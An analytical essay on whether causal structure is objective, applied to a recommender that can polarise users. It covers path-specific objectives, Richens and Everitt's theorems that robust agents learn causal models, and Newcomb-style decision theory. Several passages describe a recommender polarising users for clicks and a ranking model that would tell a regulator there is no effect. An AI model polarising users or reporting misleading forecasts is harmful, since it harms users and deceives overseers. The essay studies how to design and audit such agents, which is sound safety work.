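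A causal law is informative only if its first event can happen more than once, so the event must be described fairly loosely, for example as "putting a penny in a ticket machine". But some time passes before the ticket comes out, and an earthquake might upset the machine in that time. We can rule that out by adding the machine's surroundings to the cause. The more we add, however, the less likely the cause is to recur, and once it includes the whole environment it almost certainly never will. Rough causal laws therefore have exceptions, and making them exact leaves them almost nothing to apply to. Russell held that advanced sciences do not look for such laws, and that the word "cause" never occurs in gravitational astronomy.

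Russell also denied that causes determine their effects in a way that effects do not determine their causes. Many different things can kill a man, so causes seem to fix their effects but not the reverse. But "death" is a loose description of one small part of the world. If the effect is instead the whole state of the world five minutes after a man drinks arsenic, then the same drink can have many different effects. On Russell's view, the apparent asymmetry comes from describing one event narrowly and the other broadly, and people go on believing in it because they imagine that causes "operate" as a person's will does.

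How much this proves is disputed. According to PhilPapers' page on *causal eliminativism*, Patrick Suppes pointed out in 1970 that physicists were by then using the word "cause" all the time, and Russell later became more accepting of causal terms in science. Even in 1912, Russell allowed that there are dependable everyday regularities, such as that stones break windows. A recommender's designer works with regularities of this kind. Users, opinions and clicks are also absent from gravitational astronomy, so the absence of causal arrows from fundamental physics is no special reason to treat the arrow from posts to opinion as optional.

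### The standpoint of someone deciding

Nancy Cartwright showed in 1979 why it is hard to do without causes. One of her examples was a letter from an insurance company whose customers may well live longer than other people, even though buying its life insurance is not a way to live longer. Whether a strategy works seems to be an objective matter, and Cartwright argued that it depends on causal laws. The recommender's designer needs the same distinction between correlation and causation to interpret a link between political posts and clicks in the logs.

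In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture marking the centenary of Russell's, Huw Price tries to keep Cartwright's distinction without adding causes to fundamental physics. He finds the beginnings of an answer in a manuscript Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. Ramsey considered how probabilities look to someone making a decision. Other people can treat her choice as a sign of what happened earlier, but for her, while she is deciding, it is irrelevant to the probability of any past event and affects only the probability of future ones. She traces each option's consequences forward, and Ramsey thought the general difference between cause and effect arises from this situation.

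Interventions in a causal model work similarly. An engineer who sees the recommender pick political posts can infer something about the user's browsing history. But when the recommender compares do(D = political) with do(D = apolitical), the history is the same in both cases.

Price concludes that the direction of causation reflects a difference in us, not a fundamental difference in reality. Russell had tried something similar but attributed the difference to memory. Price replies that memory covers only a small part of the past, and that people can predict some future events. Russell also defined an effect as something later than its cause, but this doesn't explain why it is useless to try to make yesterday's lottery ticket a winner, even for somebody who hasn't heard the result.

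Price and Peter Menzies had defended an agency theory of causation in the early 1990s. They compared causation to a secondary quality such as colour, which we explain partly through how things look to observers like us. On their account, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. "Bringing about" is itself a causal phrase, so the account looks circular. Menzies and Price answered that people learn from their own experience of acting what it is to bring something about. Price later called his position *causal perspectivalism*.

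This is a better case for standpoint-dependence than Russell's, because it explains why some strategies work and others don't. But it gives a designer very little freedom, just as nobody can decide to see a tomato as blue even if its colour depends on observers. The standpoint of someone deciding also separates what has already happened from what may result from the choice. The user's opinion after seeing the posts is one of those possible results, and Ramsey's account gives no reason to leave it out, since someone who deliberates in his way counts every consequence they can trace.

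### Causes relative to a set of decisions

Defining causes by what an agent can change need not leave the idea of a standpoint vague. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) starts from acts, consequences and states of the world. A state of the world settles what would happen under every available act, including those the agent does not choose. For someone deciding whether to quit smoking, one possible state is "cancer if I continue, no cancer if I quit", and another is "cancer either way".

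A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state the agent considers possible, it has the same value whichever act she chooses. There is also a limited version. X is unresponsive to the decisions D *in states limited by* Y if any two acts that leave Y the same also leave X the same:

for every possible state s and all acts d₁ and d₂, if Y(s, d₁) = Y(s, d₂), then X(s, d₁) = X(s, d₂).

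A set of variables Y causes X with respect to D if D can make a difference to X only by making a difference to Y, and this would no longer hold if any variable were removed from Y. Suppose a doctor can recommend a drug, and the patient then decides whether to take it. If the recommendation can make a difference to her recovery only by making a difference to whether she takes the drug, then taking the drug is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation.

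An outcome can respond to a decision without being correlated with it. Someone who bets on a fair coin has an even chance of winning whichever side she picks. Whether she wins still responds to her bet, because however the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses.

The answer to a causal question can change with the decisions under consideration. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether a person's gender causes breast cancer. Someone might reasonably believe that it does if the decision is genetic surgery at conception, but not if the decision is a sex-change operation at birth. They argue that the question is unclear until someone specifies the decision.

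On this definition, the user's opinion does not count as a cause of her clicks if the only decision is which posts to show. In any given state of the world, the choice of posts determines whether she clicks, so the set of causes doesn't need to include her opinion. Opinion becomes a cause once we add a second decision that can change it while the posts stay the same, such as whether a friend talks to her about politics. Heckerman and Shachter allow this second decision to be purely imaginary, as long as the person making the causal claim names it.

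Whoever builds the model can therefore choose which decisions to consider, but after that the definition leaves no room for preference. Whether opinion responds to posts depends on what the agent believes would happen under each act, and Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can answer such questions. For the recommender, opinion does respond, and will as long as political and apolitical posts are both among the options. A designer who wants the system to leave this effect out is asking it to disregard a causal judgement rather than revise it.

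### Recovering a causal model from preferences

Economists have long inferred people's beliefs and desires from their choices. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how to also infer their causal beliefs. It considers a decision maker who ranks every possible intervention on a given list of variables, including conditional interventions such as "if the user is moderate, show political posts; otherwise do nothing".

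An agent's indifference between interventions reveals her causal beliefs. Suppose a platform manager cares about users' opinions but is indifferent between showing a user political posts and showing her the same posts while also polarising her by some other means. The natural explanation is that the manager thinks the posts alone will polarise her. Halpern and Piermont build their axioms on such comparisons.

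| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | If two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions overall in every situation, the decision maker cannot rank each action in the first list at least as high as its counterpart in the second, and one of them strictly higher |
| Model uniqueness | Once the values of the outside factors are settled, the decision maker treats at most one complete description of the situation as possible |
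| Definiteness | After any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that it would make no difference to impose as well |
| Centeredness | Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else |
| Recursivity | No variable affects itself through a chain of other variables |

Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some causal model, some probabilities p over the outside factors c, and some utility function V over outcomes together reproduce the ranking. The decision maker then finds A at least as good as B if and only if

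Σ over c of p(c) × V(outcome of A given c) ≥ Σ over c of p(c) × V(outcome of B given c).

Several causal models may reproduce the same ranking, because choices don't reveal differences that the decision maker doesn't care about. A stronger version of definiteness, under which exactly one value makes no difference, is needed to make the causal model unique, and it does so for all the outside circumstances that the decision maker considers possible. The theorem does not establish that the probabilities or the utilities are unique. An agent that cares only about clicks would fail the stronger condition. If somebody sets the clicks directly, the agent no longer cares what the user's opinion is, so its choices cannot show what it expects the opinion to be.

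The modeller also has to supply the variables and say which ones the decision maker can intervene on. Halpern and Piermont note that this depends on the situation. For example, the Federal Reserve can set the interest rate, but a company thinking of borrowing money has to take it as given.

The theorem gives one precise sense in which causal claims belong to an agent. Two people can satisfy every axiom and have different causal models, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them is right. But neither person can choose a model at will while keeping the same preferences, and an observer can be wrong about which model either of them has.

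The result has an odd consequence for agents that ignore one of their effects. Suppose Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific recommender, with apolitical posts as the default, could also rank actions that set a user's opinion directly. For a user whom apolitical posts would leave moderate, it values political posts at 3 clicks per hundred, because it predicts her clicks using the opinion she would have had under the default. It puts the same value on showing her political posts while also making her moderate. By Halpern and Piermont's test, the recommender's preferences therefore imply that political posts leave her moderate.

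The recommender's learned model may still contain the arrow from posts to opinion if its designer deleted the arrow only for ranking. An agent that models its effect on opinion but ignores it when choosing has the same preferences over single decisions as an agent that has never learned about the effect. Over time, however, the agent that has never learned about the effect can mistake the polarisation it causes for a fact about its users.

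"The agent's model" can therefore mean either the model that best explains the agent's choices or the model the agent uses to predict what will happen. A designer has a lot of freedom over the first but much less over the second, because it has to produce accurate forecasts.

### Leong's circle

If counterfactuals are tools that agents construct, there should be some account of what makes a counterfactual good. In posts on the forum LessWrong, Chris Leong looked for such an account and concluded that it would itself have to use counterfactuals.

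Leong asked why nobody believes that the world would explode if they published a blog post. The natural answer, that an agent with such beliefs would do badly, depends on comparing how different agents would do across a range of possible worlds, and somebody has to say which worlds are possible. An agent will judge that agents who share its view of what is possible make the best decisions. Leong concluded that counterfactuals make sense only from within counterfactual reasoning. He did not think this discredits them, because he thinks all justification is circular in the end, and that the alternative is to stop at a claim with no justification. One critic in the discussion replied that nobody would accept "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000", so a defender of circular reasoning must explain which circles are acceptable.

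*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, which won Leong's prize for the best response, argues that causality is real and that counterfactuals are altered versions of a causal system that people make up for convenience. It then tries to reduce the circularity. A developer choosing which program to run needs only counterfactuals about what would happen if she ran one program or another. Suppose two programs behave alike, except that the first more often chooses the action with the best expected effects. If a program influences the world only through its outputs, the developer should expect better results from the first. So anyone who accepts counterfactuals about programs has a reason to build programs that use counterfactuals about actions. The essay acknowledges that its proof relies on unrealistic assumptions, including unlimited computing power.

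The essay also suggests that evolution provides a starting point outside the circle. Many slightly different organisms actually live, and those that reproduce more become more common. This describes what happens without comparing imagined worlds. The essay admits that some circularity may return with the further claim that certain organisms reproduced more *because* they reasoned causally. A commenter objected that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory.

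Others in the discussion doubted that counterfactuals raise any special problem. They saw a counterfactual as a predictive model's output for an input that didn't occur, and thought it was as reliable as the model. This works well for a claim such as "political posts would get 9 clicks per hundred", which a platform can test by showing them, but less well for the 3.6 clicks that political posts would get if opinions stayed as apolitical posts would leave them. Most users never see political posts while holding those opinions, so a model could be accurate about everything that happens and still get that number wrong.

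The circle doesn't mean a designer can choose counterfactuals freely, since Leong was asking why some of them are crazy. His natural answer doesn't support leaving an effect out, either. If good counterfactuals are those that help an agent do well, and doing well means getting clicks, the recommender should count its effect on opinion, because that brings in 9 clicks per hundred instead of 4.7. In the ice-cream world, the path-specific agent does better than the ordinary one only after the penalty for pushing is applied, and that penalty came from what the designers wanted, not from a theory of counterfactuals.

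### From "in the model" to "free to choose"

Even if which variables respond to an action is a feature of the agent's causal model, and the designer builds that model, it doesn't follow that the designer is free to decide which variables respond. An argument for that conclusion also needs the premise that nothing constrains a model's features except the preferences of the person who builds it.

Probabilities are a good test of that premise. Bayesian probability theory treats them as a reasoner's degrees of belief, as Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, explains. Suppose two platforms want to know what share of users will become polarised while seeing only apolitical posts. One starts with an estimate of 50%, held as weakly as if it had observed two users and one had become polarised. The other starts with 90%, as if it had observed ten users and nine had become polarised.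 Each then observes 1,000 new users, of whom 100 become polarised. The standard Bayesian calculation for this case adds the imagined users to the real ones, which gives

(1 + 100) / (2 + 1,000) ≈ 10.1% and (9 + 100) / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 10.8%.

The estimates are still degrees of belief, but the evidence has brought them close together. A platform that insisted on 90% would be mistaken, although that estimate was once permissible.

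Causal beliefs respond to evidence too. If a platform assigned posts by coin flip, everyone who saw the political posts would become polarised, compared with one in ten of the others. Anyone who claimed posts have no effect on opinion would have to explain this difference some other way.

Loftus (2024), in *Position*, comes closer than most to treating causal models as things that people choose. Loftus recommends asking whether a model is useful for a certain purpose instead of whether it is correct. Classical mechanics, for example, is a good choice for controlling a car even though it is wrong at very high speeds. Loftus also accepts that people may adopt some causal assumptions for reasons that the data cannot settle. But usefulness depends on getting the relevant arrows right. If X predicts Y, then X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both, and the predictions may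 be equally accurate in each case. Someone can change Y by changing X only in the first case, and a person who wrongly assumes it may waste money or hurt people. Loftus considers it an advantage that experiments can refute causal models in more ways than they can refute purely predictive ones. Loftus also cites Richens and Everitt's theorem that a model that keeps predicting well through enough changes in conditions entails an approximate causal model of whatever produces the data.

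The comparison with probabilities is imperfect. Ortega argues that Bayesian probability can describe an agent only if causal interventions are added, because an agent must update its beliefs differently on its own actions than on its observations. Some causal claims are also harder to test. No experiment can measure how often moderate users would click on political posts in the invented recommender, so no evidence could refute a designer who set the figure at 3% or 6%, even though the path-specific recommender's choice of posts depends on it. Choosing the figure that produces the preferred behaviour would be a poor way to estimate the effect.

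None of the writers discussed here accepts that only preference constrains a causal model. Price ties causation to a situation that everyone who deliberates shares, and Heckerman and Shachter tie it to what a person believes each decision would change. Even Leong, who is the most willing to call counterfactuals a human construction, assumes that some constructions are worse than others.

The designer would have this freedom on a weaker premise, that the model an agent uses to *rank* its actions does not have to be true. Holtman accepts this in treating the planning world as a specification. The premise does not depend on whether causes are part of the world. A designer could believe that causation is as objective as mass, know exactly how posts change opinions, and still have the recommender rank posts as though they had no effect on opinions. A designer who agreed with Russell would still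 need an accurate learned model, because the path-specific calculation depends on the opinions that the default posts would really produce. The freedom comes from separating prediction from ranking.

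## What causal realism settles and what it leaves open

Causal realists think that causal structure is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If they are right, a designer who deletes the arrow from posts to opinion is leaving out something real. A realist might hope that if the world settles which effects an action has, it also settles which ones an agent should count.

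### Causes that nobody has to bring about

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defends *interventionism*, the view that X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. Agency theories, such as Menzies and Price's, also treat causes as ways of changing things, but Woodward's interventions don't need an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that an intervention I on X has to meet if it is to show whether X causes Y:

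1. I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on whatever usually determines it.
2. I does not affect Y except through X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

Suppose a platform assigns posts by coin flip to find out whether the posts affect opinion. The flip breaks the second condition if the platform tells users which group they are in and some of them become more extreme out of annoyance. It breaks the third if an employee who has read the browsing histories rigs the coin. A server fault that showed some users apolitical posts could meet all four conditions without anyone intending it, and would then be what scientists call a natural experiment.

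The conditions also explain why a free act is not enough to reveal a cause. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings storms, so low readings and storms go together. Menzies and Price would say the reading doesn't cause the storm, because the association would disappear if somebody set the dial freely. But a person can look at the air pressure and freely choose to set the dial to match it. The association then survives, although the dial still doesn't affect the weather. Woodward's third condition excludes this case, and his second excludes the case where an experimenter freely gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expected to.

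Agency theories also struggle with causes that nobody can manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, and no one can move continental plates. Menzies and Price answered that seismologists can manipulate artificial models that resemble the plates. But a model resembles the plates in the right way only if the same causes operate in both, and the agency theory was supposed to explain causation without presupposing it. An interventionist needs only a fact about what would have happened if the friction had been different. Price has since argued that the two kinds of theory differ less sharply than this suggests.

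Interventionism is also circular, because all four of its conditions mention causes, so it can't explain causation in non-causal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this circularity is harmless, since checking the conditions doesn't require knowing whether X causes Y. The platform has to know how its coin works and what else the coin affects, but it can then learn from the experiment whether posts change opinions.

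Removing the agent from the definition of causation changes what counts as a cause in the recommender. Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, a user's opinion does not cause her clicks if the only decision is which posts to show. Under Woodward's, her opinion causes her clicks as long as changing it by some other means would change them, even if nobody has the means or has thought of trying.

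Interventionism also settles what to hold fixed when working out what an action would do. One finds the total effect of posts on clicks by letting the user's opinion respond, and the direct effect by holding her opinion in place with a second intervention.

One of the two effects can be zero when the other is not. Suppose polarised users clicked on 4.7% of political posts, not 9%, with the other figures as before. Political and apolitical posts would then get the same number of clicks, so switching from apolitical to political posts would have no total effect. But with opinions held as apolitical posts would leave them, the switch would lose about 1.5 clicks per hundred posts, and the change in opinions would restore them. Both findings would be true, and a realist has no reason to call either the real effect of the posts.

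### Where the direction of causation comes from

Woodward's account doesn't explain why causes come before their effects. The fundamental laws of physics seem to permit any process to run in either direction, and Price concluded that the direction of causation reflects something about people who deliberate. Albert (2000), in *Time and Chance*, and Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, look for the origin of that direction in the early universe instead.

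The argument starts from entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter would give the same large-scale appearance. Suppose an ice cube has half melted in warm water. Nearly all the arrangements that look like this half-melted cube will lead to more melting. But because the laws of physics work equally well in reverse, nearly all of them also came from a more melted state. The same statistics that correctly predict more melting therefore imply, absurdly, that the cube formed by itself in lukewarm water.

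Albert and Loewer avoid this by adding the *past hypothesis*, the claim that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. They also treat every microscopic arrangement compatible with that state as equally probable. Loewer counts both additions as laws of nature because they make physics much more informative and only slightly less simple.

The past hypothesis also helps explain why the present contains records of the past but not of the future. A footprint shows that somebody walked on the beach, but only if the sand was soft and damp beforehand. Every record depends on an earlier condition of this kind. The low-entropy beginning plays that role for the universe as a whole, and no comparable condition constrains the universe's future.

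Loewer uses this to say what would happen if someone made a different decision. Let M(t) be the large-scale state of the world at time t, and let D be a decision, which Loewer treats as an event in the brain too small to show up in M(t). The claim "if she decided on D, the probability of B would be x" is true when

P(B | M(t), D) = x,

with the laws and the past hypothesis taken as given. Comparing two decisions therefore means keeping M(t) the same, along with every record it contains. Past events that have left records stay as probable as they were, whichever decision she makes. The future has left no records, and a tiny difference in her brain may grow into a large difference in what happens. If Nixon had decided to launch the missiles, nuclear war would have become likely, but the probability of any recorded event of the previous week would have been the same.

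Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, calls Albert's account of this asymmetry the most influential. An awkward consequence of the account is that, if the laws are deterministic, a different decision would have required a slightly different microscopic past. Loewer accepts this but replies that people can't control the past this way, because they don't know which microscopic differences go with which decision.

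The account also answers Paul Horwich's complaint about David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Lewis judged a counterfactual by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, using special rules for similarity. Horwich objected that the rules had no appeal apart from giving the right verdicts, and that it was a mystery why people would care about that sort of similarity. Loewer can say that people care about his conditionals because a person whose expectations match these probabilities is more likely to get what she wants.

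This is a good reason for an agent to treat the recorded past as settled and the future as open, but it doesn't justify treating any part of the future as settled. A user's opinion after she sees the posts is in the future, so a recommender whose world model represented that opinion as beyond its influence would be treating it like her browsing history.

It is less clear how far all this supports the arrows in a causal graph. Loewer says that he has given no account of causation. The thesis *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of causation* tries to connect his work to structural causal models but finds these models poorly suited to the counterfactuals in his account, whose outcomes are probabilities. *The Physical Foundations of Causation* (2005) denies that physics supports a reduction of the everyday notion of cause, which people use to assign responsibility. So the statistical account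 gives some physical basis to the direction of the arrow from posts to opinion, but nobody has derived the arrow itself from the state of the early universe.

### One resistor, two causal models

An example from electronics shows how causal claims can depend on the world even when all observations are the same. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, discusses a puzzle from another member of the forum LessWrong. If a 1 kΩ resistor is connected to a supply that maintains 1 volt, a current of 1 milliamp flows through it, and an engineer would say that the voltage causes the current. If the same resistor is connected to a source that maintains 1 milliamp, there is 1 volt across it, and the engineer would say that the current causes the voltage. Because the measurements are identical, the causal story can look like just a habit of engineers.

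Wentworth replies that the two circuits respond differently to changes. Suppose somebody takes out the resistor and puts in one of 2 kΩ.

| Circuit | With the 1 kΩ resistor | With a 2 kΩ resistor |
|---|---|---|
| Supply that maintains 1 V | 1 V and 1 mA | 1 V and 0.5 mA |
| Source that maintains 1 mA | 1 V and 1 mA | 2 V and 1 mA |

A model with an arrow from voltage to current predicts the first row correctly, and a model with the opposite arrow predicts the second. Each would be wrong about the other circuit. The puzzle arises from thinking about the resistor alone, but the supply is also part of the system and determines how it responds.

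A commenter objected that Wentworth was explaining counterfactuals with more counterfactuals. Unless somebody swaps the resistor, a claim about what would happen if they did is still about something that didn't happen. Wentworth agreed, and said counterfactuals are ultimately part of the "map", the forum's word for a model, and not part of the territory it describes. But he thought this left much less room for subjectivity than it seems to, because a map has to match the territory to be useful, and an accurate map is useful for many goals. He compared counterfactuals to probabilities, which are also in the map but can't be chosen at will.

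For a designer, it makes little practical difference whether counterfactuals are part of the world or only part of our models of it. A designer who works from the wrong model of a circuit will get the wrong current either way.

Another commenter pointed out that real current sources usually contain a voltage supply that adjusts itself until the current is right, so voltage still drives current inside the box. Wentworth accepted this and offered the thermostat as a simpler case. Physically, a thermostat involves a loop, since temperature and heating affect each other. But it is still right to say that turning the dial causes the room to warm up, and wrong to say that the later warmth caused the dial to be turned. Wentworth suggested that the purpose of a feedback controller is to make a system behave, at the level of its dials, as if it had a different causal structure. He suspected that reversing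 an arrow always takes something like a controller with a model of the system inside it, but he called this speculative.

A recommender can be a controller of this kind. For example, it might keep its users' opinions constant by sending calming posts whenever a friend starts to polarise one of them. The platform's logs would then show constant opinions whatever friends said, and an analyst might conclude that friends have no influence. The analyst's model would predict well until the recommender broke down. An agent that keeps a variable constant therefore changes the causal structure that everyone else faces, whereas an agent that ignores its effect on the variable changes only how it ranks its own actions.

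### What a robust agent has to know

A designer who doesn't want a recommender to exploit its effect on opinion might try to keep it from learning that the effect exists. A theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) limits how well this can work. It shows that an agent that does well enough under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

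The agent makes a single decision in an environment of variables connected by causal arrows. It observes some of the variables, chooses an action and receives a utility. Its *regret*, δ, is the best possible expected utility minus its own. The environment can change through interventions that alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or shifting it by a fixed amount, or through random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

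In this setting, for almost all environments, the optimal policies under all such changes determine the whole causal graph behind the utility and its probabilities. If the agent's regret is at most δ instead of zero, its policies determine an approximation of the graph and its probabilities. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing from the approximate graph.

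The proof works by looking for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a user is moderate or polarised, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. An observer doesn't know the proportion p of polarised users but can watch the agent guess. Now suppose that somebody polarises each user with probability q and otherwise leaves her alone. The chance that she is polarised becomes q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent switches its guess from "moderate" to "polarised" when this passes one half. If the switch happens at q = 4/9, then

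p = (1/2 − 4/9) / (1 − 4/9) = 0.1.

The observer has learned the proportion from the agent's behaviour alone. If she then sets the news to "scandal", repeats the procedure, and finds that the switch has moved to q = 2/7, then p is now 0.3 and the agent must be treating the news as a cause of opinion.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. An agent with an accurate causal model can find the best policy for *any* utility function over the environment's variables, under any of the changes. A recommender that learned how posts affect opinion in order to win clicks could use the same model to keep people moderate.

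The theorem assumes that the utility function is known, that the best action depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies without changing its average. The most important restriction for this question is that the agent's action cannot affect its utility through the environment. The theorem covers an agent that guesses a user's opinion, but not one that shows her posts that change her opinion and thereby her clicks. The original theorem therefore leaves out every case in which anyone would want to hold some variables fixed.

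Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction only simplified the proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version without it, for agents whose actions do affect their environment. A click-maximising recommender that adapts well to enough changes must therefore have learned that political posts polarise people, and hiding the evidence would prevent it from adapting that well.

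A related result replaces changes in the environment with changes in the agent's goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then recover the probability P of any one-step change in the environment from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

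√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.1 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 201 steps. In experiments with small random environments, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, and shows that less general agents are enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history, so anything they know about their situation must be in their memory.

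Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without having learned anything about how likely its actions are to bring about each outcome. A short-sighted recommender might ignore users' tastes only because it has not learned how it affects them. If its designers later train it on longer-term goals, it will have to learn more about that effect, and it may start to use what it learns.

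None of these results guarantees that an agent has learned about an effect it already ignores. The path-specific recommender gets 4.7 clicks per hundred posts when it could get 9, so its regret in clicks is high and the theorem doesn't apply. One could instead measure regret by the recommender's own score, but that score depends on the opinions that apolitical posts would produce, not on how political posts affect opinion. Such a recommender, if it had only a single decision to make, could adapt perfectly by its own score without having learned that political posts polarise people. A designer who wants it to learn this would also have to train it to make forecasts.

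### A false belief or a way of scoring actions

An experiment that met Woodward's conditions could establish that posts change opinions, and a designer who denied it would be wrong. But the experiment would not show that the recommender ought to count the change. A recommender that maximises total clicks and one that leaves out its effect on opinion can use identical causal models and still choose different posts.

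People also set aside some effects they know their choices will have. An elected judge may know that a verdict will lose her votes and ignore that when she decides the case. We wouldn't say she has a false belief about the voters. The existence of causes doesn't establish that a rational agent counts all the consequences it foresees. A realist who insists on this is adding a theory of rational choice.

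An agent that ignores an effect can still hold a false belief, if it predicts that the effect will not occur. A recommender makes this mistake if it believes that users' opinions are independent of its posts, with one user in ten polarised. It does not make this mistake if it knows that its posts affect opinions but leaves that effect out of its ranking, with apolitical posts as the default.

| | Believes that opinion is independent of posts | Knows the effect but leaves it out of the ranking |
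|---|---|---|
| Score for political posts | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Clicks it predicts if it shows political posts | 3.6 | 9 |
| Share of users it expects to be polarised afterwards | 10% | 100% |
| Choice if its goal becomes keeping users moderate | Indifferent | Apolitical posts |

The two agents choose the same posts, but asking them for forecasts would tell them apart, if they answer from the model they use to predict. Changing the goal would also work, because an agent that knows about the effect can use that knowledge for a new purpose. Richens and colleagues recover an agent's model in much the same way, by giving it goals it could meet in either of two ways and seeing which it tries.

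The difference starts to matter if a fault shows political posts to 14% of users and neither agent can see which users are polarised. All of those users become polarised, as does a tenth of the rest, so 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.1 = 22.6% of users are polarised. That is just above 2/9 (about 22.2%), the threshold at which the agent that believes in independence switches to political posts. This agent can't attribute the rise to the fault, so it starts showing political posts to everyone. The agent that knows about the effect can attribute the rise to the fault and keep showing apolitical posts to new users.

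A designer who confuses the two may build the wrong one. The easiest way to get a click-maximiser to disregard its effect on opinion might be to remove evidence of that effect from its training data. The agent would behave well at first, but as it gathered its own data and adapted to new conditions, it would have to learn about the effect to keep its regret low. Nothing would then stop it from polarising users for clicks. A rule about scoring doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance, so it wouldn't weaken in this way as the agent learned, and better evidence would improve the estimate of what users' opinions would have been under the default.

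The opposite confusion is to treat the rule as a bug. An engineer reviewing the recommender might notice that it scores political posts at 3.6 when tests show they get 9 clicks per hundred. If she corrects the score to match the tests, she restores the incentive her colleagues removed.

People may also mistake the scores for forecasts. In the variant where moderate users already prefer political posts, the path-specific recommender polarises everyone as a side effect, but in the model it uses for ranking, the share of polarised users stays at 10%. A company that used that model to tell a regulator how the system was affecting opinion would report no effect. The company needs to keep a separate forecast of what its system will do and check it against what happens.

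Learning and planning are easiest to keep apart in an agent like Holtman's, which has a separate model for each. A single neural network trained to pick posts may have no such division. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An engineer who found the arrow from posts to opinion inside such a network would still have to test whether it affects which posts the network picks.

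## What decision theories hold fixed when an agent deliberates

Even an agent that counts every effect of its actions has to hold something fixed. To compare political posts with apolitical ones, a recommender must make the same assumptions in both cases about the user who will see them. Decision theorists disagree about what to hold fixed. Most of them are not trying to make an agent safe, so their arguments may offer reasons for a choice that don't depend on what a designer wants.

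*Causal decision theory* puts into the background whatever the agent's act does not affect. In the version David Lewis published in 1981, the agent considers a list of hypotheses K, each a complete account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. Brian Skyrms had used complete specifications of the relevant factors outside her influence. Either way, the value of an act A is

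U(A) = Σ over K of P(K) × u(A, K),

where u(A, K) is the value she can expect from A if K is true. The weights P(K) are the same for every act.

The recommender needs two hypotheses: that the user will stay moderate unless she sees political posts (probability 0.9), and that her friends or the news will polarise her anyway (probability 0.1). The rule then again gives 4.7 clicks per hundred for apolitical posts and 9 for political ones. It holds fixed what her friends do, but not her opinion after seeing the posts, because the posts affect it. The path-specific recommender holds that opinion fixed too, which is how it gets a score of 3.6 for political posts.

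### Newcomb's problem

An agent could use something other than her causal beliefs to decide what to hold fixed. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a standard version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A game show gives a contestant an opaque box and lets her also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would leave the transparent box, and nothing otherwise. She is 99% confident that the forecast is right, whichever choice she makes, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

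*Evidential decision theory* replaces P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of K given that she does A:

V(A) = Σ over K of P(K | A) × u(A, K).

Taking only the opaque box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under the causal rule, the probability p that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts, so taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

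Causal theorists point out that if the contestant could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, so she already knows what she would do with more information. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars. The two sides agree about the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the causal structure. They disagree about whether the probability that the box is full should vary with an act that is evidence about its contents but doesn't affect them.

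Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers, proposed a third rule in 2017. In their *functional decision theory*, an agent treats her decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks what would follow from each answer it could return. If the predictor modelled that function, the forecast varies with the answer, so she should take one box.

| Rule | Probability of a full box | Value of one box | Value of both |
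|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | p for either act | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Evidential | 0.99 or 0.01, because the act is evidence of the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Functional | 0.99 or 0.01, because the forecast depends on the same function | $990,000 | $11,000 |

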